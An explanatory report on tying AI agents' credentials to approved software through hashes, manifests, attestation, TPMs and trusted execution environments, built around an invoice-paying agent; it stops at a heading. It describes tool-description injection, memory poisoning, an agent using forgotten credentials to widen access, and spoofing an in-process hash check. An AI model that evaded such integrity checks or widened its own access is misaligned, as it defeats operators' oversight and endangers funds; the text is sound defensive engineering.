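# Binding an AI agent's credentials to its software: hashes, attestation and access control

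## What it means to bind a credential to software

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as functions that search a mailbox or send a bank transfer. To access anything of value, an agent needs a credential, which is data that a resource accepts as grounds for access, such as a certificate, token or key. An ordinary credential is not tied to the software that presents it. Binding a credential to software means making it work only for software that somebody has approved, and fail once that software changes. Computer scientists worked out the idea for operating systems in the early 1990s, and it has a new use now that companies let agents handle customer records and money.

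### An agent that pays invoices

A company that receives a few hundred supplier invoices a month might run an agent to pay them. The agent reads the invoices in a mailbox, looks up each supplier's bank details in a database, and sends instructions to a payment system. All three resources accept the same API key, a long random string that the agent sends with every request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of calls through which one program uses another.) The payment system compares the key in each request with the one in its records and makes the payment if they match.

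On Monday a developer replaces the language model with a cheaper one. On Tuesday somebody deletes the sentence about holding payments to new bank accounts from the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any invoice. On Wednesday a contractor adds a tool that forwards attachments to an outside address. Nobody at the company has approved any of these versions. The key works on all three days because the comparison of two strings does not depend on the model, the prompt or the tools. It would also work for a thief's script that contains no language model.

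Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write in *Back to the Future*, a post that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published on 27 August 2026, that static keys "do not prove identity". They explain that any person or service that gets hold of a key can use it, and that developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. According to figures cited in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards and research by Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9% treat an agent as an identity of its own.

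### Hashes, signatures and keys

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a function computes from data. The widely used SHA-256 turns any input, whether a one-line prompt or a model file of many gigabytes, into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, but deleting a single comma from the invoice agent's prompt gives one that looks unrelated. Different inputs with the same hash must exist, since there are more possible files than possible hashes. For a sound function, though, nobody knows a practical way to find two such inputs, so a short hash can identify a large program. It doesn't show who wrote the program, and anyone who has the file can compute it.

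A digital signature shows who signed a message. The signer has a secret private key and a mathematically related public key, which anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that it has not changed since. A certificate is a signed statement that connects a public key with a name or other facts about its holder. If the company's certificate authority (the service that signs such statements) certifies that a public key belongs to the invoice agent, every system that trusts the authority can recognise the agent's signatures.

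The invoice agent's API key is a bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. The alternative is proof of possession, in which the presenter adds a fresh signature to show that it holds the private key tied to the credential. A thief who copies the token from a log file cannot produce that signature. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend one such standard, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, to protect against many kinds of token theft.

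Proof of possession does not, by itself, detect a change to the agent, such as an edited prompt. If the private key is in a file that the agent's process can read, the altered agent can read the same file and produce signatures that are just as valid as before. A signature identifies the key but not the software that used it. To rule out an altered agent, someone has to check what software is running before the agent may use the key.

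### Evidence about what is running

A measurement is a hash that a machine computes from software while loading or running it, to be compared with the approved value. The agent cannot be trusted to measure itself, because an altered agent could send the approved value. The measurement has to come from something beneath the agent, such as the operating system or a trusted execution environment, which is a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine.

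Attestation gives someone evidence, usually signed, of what software is running, so that they can decide whether to trust it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe three roles in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with the values it expects, called reference values, and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to make its own decision. In one of the document's opening examples, a bank's systems refuse to transact with any system not known to be in a good state.

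For the invoice agent, the attester is the machine the agent runs on. The verifier could be a service that the company's security staff maintain, with a list of approved hashes. The relying party could be the payment system itself or an issuer, which is a service that checks evidence about an agent and grants the credentials the payment system accepts.

The architecture contains two separate appraisals. The verifier applies a policy to the evidence, checking whether a measurement matches one that was approved. The relying party then applies its own policy to the verifier's result, and may still refuse. So a payment system can enforce payment limits without keeping a list of software hashes or sharing those limits with the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues draw a related distinction between trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, and trust, which is a choice one makes about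 it. Evidence also has to be recent, because a genuine measurement from last week can't show whether someone edited the prompt this morning.

### The basic rule

Authentication establishes the source of a request, and authorization determines whether that source may have what it requests. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) phrase these as two questions, "Who said this?" and "Who is trusted to access this?" They also place a guard, called a reference monitor, in front of every object to examine each request for it. This report calls that guard the gate. It is outside the agent, and every request must pass its check before reaching an account, a database or a payment system.

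With measurement added, the rule for the gate is this. It grants a request only if the measured hash equals an approved hash and the gate's policy allows the request. In symbols, for a request *r*:

$$\text{grant}(r) \;\Rightarrow\; h_{\text{measured}} \in \text{Approved} \;\wedge\; \text{Policy}(r) = \text{allow}$$

The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because a company may add others, such as a signature from the finance director for payments above a certain sum. The approved hash covers a manifest, which lists the agent's components. Four requests to the payment system show how the two conditions work together.

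| Request | Hash | Policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approved agent asks to pay €1,200 to a supplier on file | matches | allows | payment |
| The agent with the edited prompt asks for the same payment | differs | allows | refusal |
| The approved agent asks to pay €90,000 to an account not on file | matches | forbids | refusal |
| The approved agent asks to pay €1,200 to a supplier on file, for goods that never arrived | matches | allows | payment |

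The last row is a wrong payment that the rule allows, because nobody altered the agent and the request is within its limits. The agent drew the wrong conclusion from an invoice. Otsuka and colleagues give a general reason to expect such cases, which is that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. A credential that verifies what an agent is therefore cannot guarantee its behavior.

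Requiring an exact match is also stricter than necessary. Birkholz and colleagues allow reference values to be used in any sort of comparison, so a check could accept, for example, every version above a certain number. An exact match gives a clearer guarantee, but any change to the prompt, whether harmless or malicious, locks the agent out until someone approves the new hash.

### Which software, for whom, with what permission

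Suppose two companies buy the same invoice agent from the same vendor and run identical copies. The copies have the same hash, but one company must not be able to pay its bills from the other's account. A matching hash therefore establishes which software is making the request, but not whom it is acting for or what it is allowed to do.

Lampson and colleagues used a notation that keeps these apart. In their example, a server receives a request from "WS as Taos as Accounting for bwl". WS is a workstation, Taos the operating system it has started, Accounting the program running on it, and bwl the user who logged in. Everything before "for" describes the machine and its software, and the name after it identifies the person whose authority the program uses. Permissions are stored separately from the expression, on the object's access control list, which the guard consults. An equivalent for the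 invoice agent might read "Server as InvoiceAgent for AccountsPayable". The database's list would allow that combination to read supplier records, and the payment system's list would allow it to make payments up to some limit.

The two halves of the expression come from separate acts. A user delegates authority to the machine, and the machine must then explicitly accept it, since a request under the joint name carries the authority of both. The delegation expires after about 30 minutes unless the user's side renews it. A program's identity does not expire with the delegation, since it remains the same program whether or not anyone is currently delegating authority to it.

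Otsuka and colleagues divide the first matter into three: the model (the trained weights), the agent (a configured deployment, with its prompt and tools) and the workload (one running process among perhaps thousands of identical ones). They distinguish all three from delegated identity, which a human or an organisation confers. These distinctions explain why checks that look sound can miss problems. A hash of the model alone would have caught Monday's swap but missed Tuesday's edit. A certificate for the workload would show that an expected process is running on an expected machine, but would give no assurance about what it does next.

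Trouble follows when one credential has to do all three jobs. If a clerk in accounts hands the agent her own password, the payment system learns for whom the agent acts and nothing about what software it is; in fact it has no sign that software is involved. The log will show that the clerk paid. Fisher and Galluzzo warn of exactly this loss of accountability when people share credentials with agents, and they single out financial transactions as a field where a party must not be able to deny afterwards what it did. The trade publication Enterprise Security Tech reports a similar warning about payments: compromised agents with excessive permissions could approve them while looking legitimate in audit logs. (Who answers in law for such a payment is a separate matter, which no credential settles.)

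### From program digests to agents

The 1992 system came from Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker. Its designers treated a program as a role that a machine can adopt, and the role needed a name. In principle, the name could be the program's full text, an idea they called instructive "though not at all practical", so they used a digest, or hash, of the text instead. A machine that does not trust its file system computes a program's digest before starting it, then looks for a certificate that links the digest to an approved name. Administrators can put approved programs in a group called trustedSW and add the group to each object's access list instead of listing every program separately.

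Lampson and colleagues had virus control in mind. An infected program has a new digest and no certificate, so the machine can refuse to load it or, if the machine can protect itself from the programs it runs, load it without the access granted to trustedSW. Both options depend on the machine, and Lampson and colleagues concede that anyone who trusts a machine to run a program must also trust its report of which program it is running. For the lowest layer, they proposed hardware that lets start-up code read a private key when the machine resets and then hides the key, so that one operating system cannot impersonate another.

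Ordinary PCs got something comparable with the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip specified by an industry consortium and first sold in 2003. It stores measurements of the software that starts on a machine and can sign them with keys it holds. In the same year, *A Trusted Open Platform* described a Microsoft design that would use such a chip. Any program could run on the machine, but access decisions would depend in part on the program's "code ID", in the simplest case a hash of its executable code. Sealed storage lets a program encrypt a secret and specify which code ID may read it back; a program with any other code ID gets an error. In an example very close to the invoice agent, a stock-trading program seals the token that authorises trades. If a Trojan horse later infects the program, the program's code ID changes and it can no longer open the token.

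The article also pointed out that an interpreter, a program that runs whatever script it receives, has the same hash regardless of the script, so its code ID means little. Agents have made this problem much larger. The article proposed hashing the interpreter and its input together, as "interpreter A, running script B".

Richard Stallman, one of the technology's opponents, called it "treacherous computing" because the same checks let a software or media company decide what people may run on machines they own. His objection is weaker when a company checks its own agent before letting it into its own database, but it still applies when the bank or the vendor writes the list of approved software.

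Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that most of the problems they describe in their post are old. People hand agents their own passwords, developers issue keys that last for years, permissions grow too broad, agents run under local user accounts, and companies rely on a human to approve each step until the human clicks "allow" by reflex. Agents increase the damage these habits can do. A payment script with an overly broad key still makes only the calls in its code, whereas an agent works from general instructions and may try several ways to reach its goal, including tools nobody expected it to use. It may also find forgotten credentials and use them to widen its access. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it, with short-lived, narrow tokens in place of static keys.

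That would solve the shared-key problem. It would not by itself catch the edited prompt, because an agent with its own short-lived token can renew it as easily after the edit as before, and nothing in the post makes a credential depend on a hash of the agent's components. NIST has treated the matter as open. The post draws on comments about NIST's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). Among other questions, NIST asked industry whether an agent's identity should be tied to hardware, software or organisational boundaries, according to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference talk. Tying identity to software makes the interpreter problem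 acute, because the program file that an operating system would normally hash may contain neither the agent's prompt nor its model.

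## Choosing what to hash

A hash of the program file alone can stay the same when the prompt or model changes, so recent designs for agents hash a manifest that also covers other components. The operator (the company that runs the agent) has to decide which components to include, because any change to an included component needs a new approval, while the rest can change without affecting the credential.

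### The components of an agent

The table below goes through the candidates for the agent that pays invoices.

| Component | What a change could do | How often it changes | Can the operator hash it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program file or container image | Skip the supplier lookup | With each release | Yes |
| Libraries | Run hostile code inside the agent | Often, through outside updates | Yes, if it fixes the versions |
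| Model weights | Alter any decision | When someone retrains or replaces the model | Only if it has the files |
| System prompt | Drop the rule about new bank accounts | Often, since it takes only a text edit | Yes |
| Tool definitions | Mislead the model about what a tool does | Often, sometimes without notice | Yes |
| Tool code | Send money elsewhere under the same description | With each release of the tool | Only if it has the code |
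| Permissions | Raise the payment limit | Rarely | Yes |
| Settings | Make output more random, or send requests to another model server | Occasionally | Yes |
| Memory | Supply a false account number | Constantly, in normal work | Yes, but the hash is soon out of date |

A container image packs a program with its libraries, so one hash can cover both, as long as the agent loads no more code after it starts. Some tools do load more. *MCP-38* (2026) lists threats to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard through which agents find and call tools, often on other machines. One entry describes a tool server that fetches its main code from an outside network. An attacker who takes over that network after the operator approves the server can replace the code without changing the hash of the installed package. Operators can avoid this with their own tools by packing all the code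 into the image and blocking downloads at run time.

A tool definition has a name, a description and a list of parameters. The model reads this text when choosing which tool to call, so changing the description can redirect the agent much as changing the prompt would. In another scenario from *MCP-38*, a security team approves a server, and weeks later an attacker rewrites the description of its file-reading tool to include instructions for sending data out. MCP has no built-in way to check for this change. *MCP-38* recommends storing a hash of each approved definition and alerting users when the definition changes.

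Tool definitions often change even when no attacker is involved. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared successive versions of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools by the latest version and deprecated another 22.1%. Names and version numbers do not reliably show these changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, found that 40.6% of the servers with more than one registered version had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier, and 4.2% had moved to a different host with no way to inform users who had already installed them. The registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, so nobody can detect a change in a tool's behaviour from its records. A company's internal tools may be more stable than those in a public registry, but the same remedy applies to both. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which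 followed an MCP registry for 89 days, proposes tying each approval to the content of a definition. It also proposes re-checking servers at intervals, because checks that concentrate on servers with a history of changes miss too many others.

Permissions could stay outside the manifest, since the gate at each resource applies its own rules. If the manifest includes them, nobody can raise the agent's payment limit without a new approval, but a routine adjustment also locks the agent out until someone approves it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes registering an agent's allowed tools along with its model, memory stores and the sources from which it retrieves text. In the paper's example, an agent approved to read a calendar later gains access to email, files or payments. The paper recommends a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, because the agent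 can then do far more even though nobody has deployed new code.

### Getting the same hash twice

A hash function works on bytes, and the same manifest can take many byte forms. In JSON, a common text format for structured data, these two lines describe the same settings:

```json
{"temperature": 0.0, "max_tokens": 4096}
{"max_tokens":4096,"temperature":0}
```

Their hashes differ because the order, the spaces and the way of writing zero differ. A canonical encoding prevents this by prescribing a single byte sequence for each content. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON. It sorts fields by name, removes optional spaces and writes numbers as JavaScript would, which turns the first line above into the second. The scheme also allows only a stricter subset of JSON, as pkg.go.dev's *JSON Canonicalization* explains. That subset forbids two fields with the same name.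 Otherwise, one program might read the first of two "prompt" fields and another program the second.

The scheme does not reorder lists, because their order can matter. If two people list the invoice agent's tools in different orders, they get different hashes unless the manifest's rules require the tools to be sorted first.

Program files have a similar problem. Compilers and packaging tools often include the build time, a folder name or the order in which they found the files in their output, so two builds of identical source code can have different hashes. To make a build reproducible, developers fix the versions of the compiler and every library, set the recorded time to a constant and sort the files. Anyone with the source code and these settings can then produce the same bytes.

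Without reproducible builds, an operator can still build the invoice agent once, hash the result and copy it to every server. The hash then shows that each server has the same file. It doesn't show that the file came from the source code reviewers read, because an attacker who controls the build machine could have added other code. With a reproducible build, a second team can build the reviewed source on another machine and compare the hashes.

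### The agent checksum in Agentic JWT

Goswami (2025), in *Agentic JWT*, proposes a credential that contains a hash of the agent's prompt, tools and configuration. (A JSON Web Token, or JWT, is a common type of signed credential.) Goswami, in *Secure Intent Protocol*, a draft specification from June 2026, sets out the computation. The draft is one person's submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force and not an agreed standard. It defines the hash, which it calls the agent checksum, as follows:

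$$C_{\text{agent}} = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{canonical}(\textit{id},\ \textit{prompt},\ \textit{tools},\ \textit{configuration})\big)$$

The *id* is the agent's name, which must be unique within its application. The *prompt* is the system prompt, and *tools* contains the name, description and parameters of each tool. The *configuration* can include the model's name, the temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the maximum length of a reply. The configuration is optional, but if an operator leaves it out, the checksum stays the same when a developer swaps the invoice agent's model for a cheaper one.

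The draft has two levels of tool checksum. The default, shallow level covers only a tool's definition, so a developer can rewrite the code behind it without registering the agent again. The deep level also covers the tool's source code, so any change to its logic requires a new registration. Implementations must support the shallow level, but the deep one is optional. The shallow level may be enough for a tool that only reads invoices, but for the tool that sends payments, it leaves out the code that decides where the money goes.

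Before hashing, the software normalises its input, which means removing differences that ought not to matter:

- In the prompt, it makes line endings uniform, deletes empty lines and strips spaces from both ends of every line.
- In tool definitions, it sorts the tools by name and drops parameters that agent frameworks add for their own use, such as `callbacks`, `tags` and `metadata`.
- In source code at the deep level, it parses the program and writes it out again in a standard layout without comments or documentation text.

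Normalisation saves the operator from pointless lockouts, but each of these rules hides some changes that matter. Suppose the prompt has a rule for foreign suppliers with an exception indented beneath it. Removing the indentation could make the exception seem to apply to all suppliers, but the checksum would stay the same. The sample code also drops parameters by name, so if a payment tool uses a parameter called `metadata`, the hash would omit it. Goswami writes that the source-code rules always detect changes in logic, but the sample code reads only the tool's own function. If that function calls another one to look up a bank account, an edit to the second function does not change the checksum.

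The draft's text also requires RFC 8785 encoding, but its sample code uses Python's ordinary JSON function with sorted fields. The results differ even for the draft's own example, an agent with a temperature of 0.0, which Python writes as `0.0` and RFC 8785 as `0`. Some field names differ too. If the agent's software followed the text and the issuer followed the sample code, the issuer would reject an unchanged agent. Goswami describes a related mistake, normalising the prompt differently on the two sides, as the most common cause of mismatches.

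The agent checksum leaves out most of the application's code. Goswami covers that code with a separate client checksum, meant to identify the application's program files, and the issuer stores both checksums. If the payment tool's code is part of the application, a change to it can still alter the client checksum when the shallow agent checksum stays the same.

*Anumati* (2026), a protocol in which an agent records its consent to another party's policies, includes a similar hash. It covers the model identifier, the list of tools, the system prompt, the temperature and any settings for retrieving outside text. This hash serves a different purpose, showing whether the agent that agreed to a policy is still configured the same way. Because the manifest has a field for its own hash, the software leaves that field empty while computing the hash and fills it in afterwards.

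### Zhou's certificate, and tools acquired later

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) deals mainly with agents that gain tools while they run. In one example, an operator certifies an agent to write and test code, and the agent then acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Its program file has not changed, so a hash of that file does not show that the agent can now reach the internet. Zhou makes the same objection to BAID, a system that identifies an agent by a cryptographic commitment to its program.

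The alternative is what Zhou calls a capability-bound certificate, an extension of the X.509 format that websites use:

$$\text{cert} = (id,\ id_{\text{parent}},\ pk,\ \mu,\ \sigma,\ \kappa,\ \rho,\ t_s,\ t_e,\ sig)$$

The fields *id* and *id*<sub>parent</sub> identify the agent and the party above it that issued the certificate, and *pk* is the agent's public key. The field μ holds the model's provider, name and version, and σ holds the tool manifest. The field κ limits how sensitive a credential the agent may use, how far it may delegate to other agents, which models it may run and how many requests it may make. The field ρ records how closely the agent's output should match if someone runs the same input again. The last three fields are the start and end of the certificate's validity period and the issuer's signature.

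For each tool *i*, the manifest contains an identifier, a version, a hash *h* and a set of permissions *P*. The certificate includes a hash of the whole manifest:

$$H^{\text{cert}} = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{canonical}(\{(sid_i,\ ver_i,\ h_i,\ P_i)\}_{i=1}^{n})\big)$$

When the agent asks for access at time *t*, the verifier computes the same hash over the agent's current tools and grants access only if *H*(*t*) = *H*<sup>cert</sup>. The browser would add an entry to the manifest and change the hash. Hashing is fast enough that there is no need to leave tools out to save time. On an Apple M2, Zhou measured about 5 microseconds for a manifest of ten tools and 52 for a hundred.

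If a tool's source code is open, *h* is a hash of that source. Otherwise, it is a hash of the tool's public description, which contains its name, version and API schema. Even a source hash leaves a gap when the server runs a compiled program, because only a reproducible build connects the hashed source to the file that runs.

Zhou calls the principle behind the certificate the capability-context separation. Capabilities are the model, the tools and their permissions, which together determine what the agent can do. They change rarely enough for a person to approve each change. Context is the conversation, the user's instructions and the agent's memory, which determine which actions the agent chooses. Context changes with every task, so if the hash included it, reading a single invoice would change the hash and the agent would lose access. Zhou therefore leaves context out of the hash and records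 hashes of inputs and outputs in a log, so that investigators can later trace where harmful text came in.

The argument about program hashes is correct for an agent that can pick up tools at run time. It is weaker for an agent whose code contains a fixed list of tools and refuses any other, because the program hash then covers the list. Zhou also overstates the case by writing that no existing framework detects when an agent's capabilities have changed. Zhou's paper cites Agentic JWT, which proposed a checksum over an agent's tools six months earlier.

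A more serious problem is that the certificate has no field for the system prompt. The operator writes the prompt and it seldom changes, so it is more like a tool definition than a conversation. Somebody could delete the invoice agent's rule about new bank accounts without changing either side of Zhou's equation.

### When memory is part of the program

Zhou accepts that the model itself does not distinguish capabilities from context, because it processes both tool definitions and conversation as sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). Only the software around the model makes this distinction. That software can block a tool that is not on the list, but it cannot control how the model responds to a text.

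How well the separation works therefore depends on how narrow the tools are. If the invoice agent's only payment tool could pay only the electricity company, the tool list would rule out most thefts, whatever the agent read. If the tool can pay any account, the text the agent reads can influence which account it pays. Tools that execute code are the extreme case, because whoever supplies the text can in effect supply the program. Zhou concedes that a certificate can record that an agent may run code without indicating which code it will run.

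Memory and retrieved text can also act as part of the program. A good test is whether the text continues to apply to later tasks and whether the model follows it as an instruction. Influence on the outcome alone is too broad a test, because every invoice influences a payment and nobody would approve a new hash for each invoice. Suppose the agent's memory contains the sentence "Payments to Supplier 114's new account need no confirmation." It affects every later invoice from that supplier, just as it would in the system prompt, but Agentic JWT would require approval for it only in the prompt.

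An operator can deal with this by dividing the memory. Standing rules go into a file that changes only after review, and the manifest includes its hash. The manifest can also cover a purchasing handbook that the agent searches, if the handbook changes only a few times a year. Facts that the agent picks up from invoices stay outside the manifest, and the payment system checks any account number among them against the supplier file. The model may still treat a sentence from an invoice as an instruction, which attackers exploit through prompt injection. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a looser approach, in which the operator registers the memory stores an agent uses and finding poisoned memory is a reason to revoke the agent's access.

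### Models on another company's servers

Many companies send requests to a model on its provider's servers and never have the weights, so their manifests can record only what the provider publishes about the model. Zhou's certificate records a provider, a name and a version. The example in Goswami's draft uses the name `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`, where the date identifies a particular release. A dated name is safer than a general name that the provider reassigns to each new release, because with a general name the model could change while the manifest stayed the same.

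Even if the manifest gives a dated model name, the hash covers only that name, not the model itself. The manifest's hash would stay the same if the provider altered the weights, ran them at lower numerical precision or placed a filter in front of them. Zhou acknowledges this limit for closed-source models and tools, and suggests rerunning recorded requests to see whether the answers have changed.

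Model signing helps when the operator downloads the weights. The publisher hashes each of the model's files, signs the list of hashes with its private key and distributes the signature with the files. Before loading the model, the operator recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. A hash on the download page gives less protection, because an attacker who can replace the files may also be able to replace the hash, but cannot forge the signature.

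A valid signature shows where the files came from and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the model is safe. An older version that the operator no longer wants may also have a valid signature, so the manifest still needs the hash of the approved version. For a hosted model, the provider can publish a signed list of files, but the customer cannot tell from it which files the provider's servers have loaded.

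Tool publishers could sign their work in a similar way. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a signed manifest that lists a tool's identity and version, the operations it offers, the permissions it requests and a time limit. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a design ready for use. With such a signature, the operator of the invoice agent could tell whether a new tool description came from the tool's publisher or from someone who had broken into the server, but would still have to decide whether to accept the description.

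### The invoice agent's manifest

A manifest for the invoice agent could look like this, with symbols in place of the actual hashes and model details:

```json
{
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "image": "h_image",
  "model": {"provider": "P", "name": "N", "version": "V"},
  "prompt": "h_prompt",
  "standing_rules": "h_rules",
  "tools": [
    {"name": "find_supplier", "definition": "d_find", "code": "c_find"},
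    {"name": "pay_supplier", "definition": "d_pay", "code": "c_pay"},
    {"name": "read_invoice", "definition": "d_read", "code": "c_read"}
  ],
  "permissions": {"read": ["mailbox", "suppliers"], "pay_limit_eur": 5000},
  "settings": {"temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 4096}
}
```

The approved value is *H* = SHA-256(canonical(manifest)). The manifest contains a separate hash for each large component, so an administrator who finds that *H* has changed can compare the entries to see which component changed. The code hashes cover all of a tool's files, including the functions it calls.

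Suppose that somebody makes these changes, one at a time:

- In the prompt, "Hold payments to new bank accounts" becomes "Flag payments to new bank accounts". The agent now makes the payment and leaves a note.
- In the code of `pay_supplier`, an edit to its main function makes the tool use the account number printed on the invoice instead of the one in the supplier database. The tool's definition stays the same.
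- In the agent's memory, a new entry gives a different bank account for Supplier 114.

| Change | Manifest above | Agent checksum, shallow | Agent checksum, deep | Zhou's manifest hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word of the prompt | changes | changes | changes | same |
| Code of `pay_supplier` | changes | same | changes | changes if it covers the source code |
| One remembered fact | same | same | same | same |

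A hash of the program file alone would reveal changes to the prompt and a tool's code only if both were inside that file.

The last row depends on how the agent uses its memory. Many agents insert remembered facts into a system prompt template before each task. Goswami's draft defines the prompt as the full text that the model receives, but its computation takes a field called `prompt_template`. If the software hashes the template, the new bank account does not change the checksum. If it hashes the finished text, the checksum changes, but it also changes whenever the agent remembers anything else, so the agent loses access during normal work. The operator can avoid both problems by hashing the template and having the payment system refuse any account that is not in the supplier file.

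## Proving that the running agent matches the approved hash

The operator has an approved hash for the invoice agent and now needs to measure the running copy. The measurement can come from a library inside the agent, the server's operating system, hardware, or someone who never accesses the server. Code inside the agent can measure the most, including the finished prompt and the current list of tools, but an altered agent can easily tamper with it. Measurements taken from outside the agent are harder to falsify but cover less.

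### A library inside the agent's process

The simplest method is a library that the developer adds to the agent's program. Before the agent asks for a credential, the library collects the prompt, tool definitions and settings from memory, computes their hash and sends it to the issuer. Goswami's Agentic JWT computes its agent checksum this way. The process takes microseconds and needs no special hardware. It would have detected Tuesday's deletion from the invoice agent's prompt.

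It would have caught the deletion because nobody tried to hide it. But the library runs in the same process as the agent's other code, which can change it. Wednesday's forwarding tool could use a single line of Python to replace the function that computes the hash with one that always returns the approved value.

One version of Zhou's certificate lets an agent prove to another company in zero knowledge, meaning without revealing its tool list, that the list's current hash equals the certified one. But the agent computes the current hash itself, so the proof shows that the two hashes are equal, not that the current one was computed from the tools the agent has loaded. The paper's threat model includes compromised agents, which would have a reason to submit the old list.

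A company can still use such a library to find honest mistakes, like an outdated settings file on a server, but it should not rely on one to keep an attacker out of the payment system.

### The host measures the process

An operating system keeps facts about every process that the process cannot rewrite. SPIRE, an open-source system that gives identities to programs, relies on these facts. It places a service on each server (SPIRE calls this service an agent, although it contains no language model), and the check has four steps:

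1. The invoice agent opens a local connection to the service and asks for a credential. It presents no password or key.
2. The service asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, which process is at the other end.
3. The service looks up facts about that process, such as its user account, the SHA-256 hash of its program file, or the container image it started from.
4. The service compares these facts with entries that an administrator registered in advance. If they match an entry, the process receives that entry's identity.

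The invoice agent never states its own hash, so an altered copy cannot simply claim the approved one. But the company has to trust the kernel, the container software, SPIRE and every administrator who can change them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, notes that anyone with enough privilege in the layers beneath a software defence can bypass it. A cloud operator, for example, can read an agent's data or alter its tools' output in transit. This risk matters less to a company that runs the agent on its own servers, because it already has to trust the people who administer them.

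SPIRE needs no special hardware. Most of the cost is in running it and updating the registered entries with each release.

The changes SPIRE can detect depend on what the administrator registers. If the administrator registers only a user account and a file path, SPIRE compares no hash at all. A hash of the program file does not detect edits to an agent written in Python, because that file is only the interpreter. A hash of the container image also covers the script, and the prompt if the developer includes it in the image. But many agents fetch their prompt from a database when they start, so someone can edit it without changing anything SPIRE examines. The operator can prevent most of these undetected changes by packing every file in the manifest into the image and making the image read-only.

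### Measured boot and the extend rule

Host measurement is worthless if someone has altered the operating system, so the next step is to measure that too. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip, keeps its measurements in registers that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend a register with a measurement *m*:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

The symbol ∥ means that the chip joins the two values end to end before hashing them. The register starts at a fixed value, here zero, when the machine resets. From then on, each program measures the next one and extends the register before handing over control. If the firmware starts a boot loader, which starts a kernel, which starts the invoice agent, the register takes these values:

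$$R_1 = H(0 \,\|\, m_{\text{loader}}), \quad R_2 = H(R_1 \,\|\, m_{\text{kernel}}), \quad R_3 = H(R_2 \,\|\, m_{\text{agent}})$$

If an attacker installs an altered kernel, the boot loader adds that kernel's hash to the register before the kernel runs, leaving a different value, *R*′<sub>2</sub>. The altered kernel can extend the register again, but hiding the change would require a measurement *x* for which *H*(*R*′<sub>2</sub> ∥ *x*) equals the expected *R*<sub>3</sub>, and finding one is impractical if the hash function is sound. Resetting the machine clears the register but also restarts the measurement sequence.

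The final value does not show which programs ran, so the machine also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier applies the extend rule to the log and checks that the result matches the value the chip signed. Then it compares each entry with the approved list. If an attacker edits the log, it will no longer produce the signed value. To make sure the signature is recent, the verifier first sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip signs it together with the registers.

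This method requires trust in the chip, its manufacturer and the first piece of firmware, which runs before anything can measure it. The chips are common in business computers, so the main burden is keeping the approved list up to date. An ordinary server loads many drivers and services, and a routine security update to any of them can change the register's value even when the agent stays the same.

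Measured boot also records software only when it loads. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the running agent and changes its code in memory, the register keeps the approved value. The chip doesn't isolate the agent either, so an administrator with full control of the running system can read the agent's memory.

### Signed reports from a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment removes most of the server's software from the list of things to trust. The processor isolates the agent's memory from the host's operating system and administrators, measures the software it loads there, and signs a report with a key that leads back to the hardware manufacturer. In simplified form:

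$$\text{report} = \text{Sign}_{\text{hardware}}\big(m,\ \text{nonce},\ H(pk)\big)$$

Here *m* is the measurement, and *pk* is a public key that the software generated inside the environment. Without *pk*, an altered agent could forward the verifier's nonce to a machine that runs the approved agent and present that machine's report as its own. With *pk* in the report, the verifier knows that the measured software has the matching private key, and can refuse any later message that does not use that key. An issuer can also release further keys to that software alone.

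According to Forough and colleagues, this evidence lets a verifier check the hardware's firmware version and patch level as well as the code. Their survey compares products that protect different parts of the system. Intel SGX protects selected parts of an application, which leaves the least software to trust. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine. That suits an agent with an interpreter and dozens of libraries, but the company must then trust everything in the virtual machine. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model.

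Attestation does not cover software outside the boundary, which for the invoice agent includes the supplier database, the payment system and any tool on another company's machine. A hosted model is also outside unless its provider runs it in a trusted execution environment and shares the evidence. Zhou writes that most services offering models over an API lack such hardware. Companies in general show more interest. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market researcher IDC, in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing (the general name for this technology) in production and 57% were testing it. Attestation also assumes that the hardware resists attack, but some attacks have succeeded.

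### How Omega measures an agent in layers

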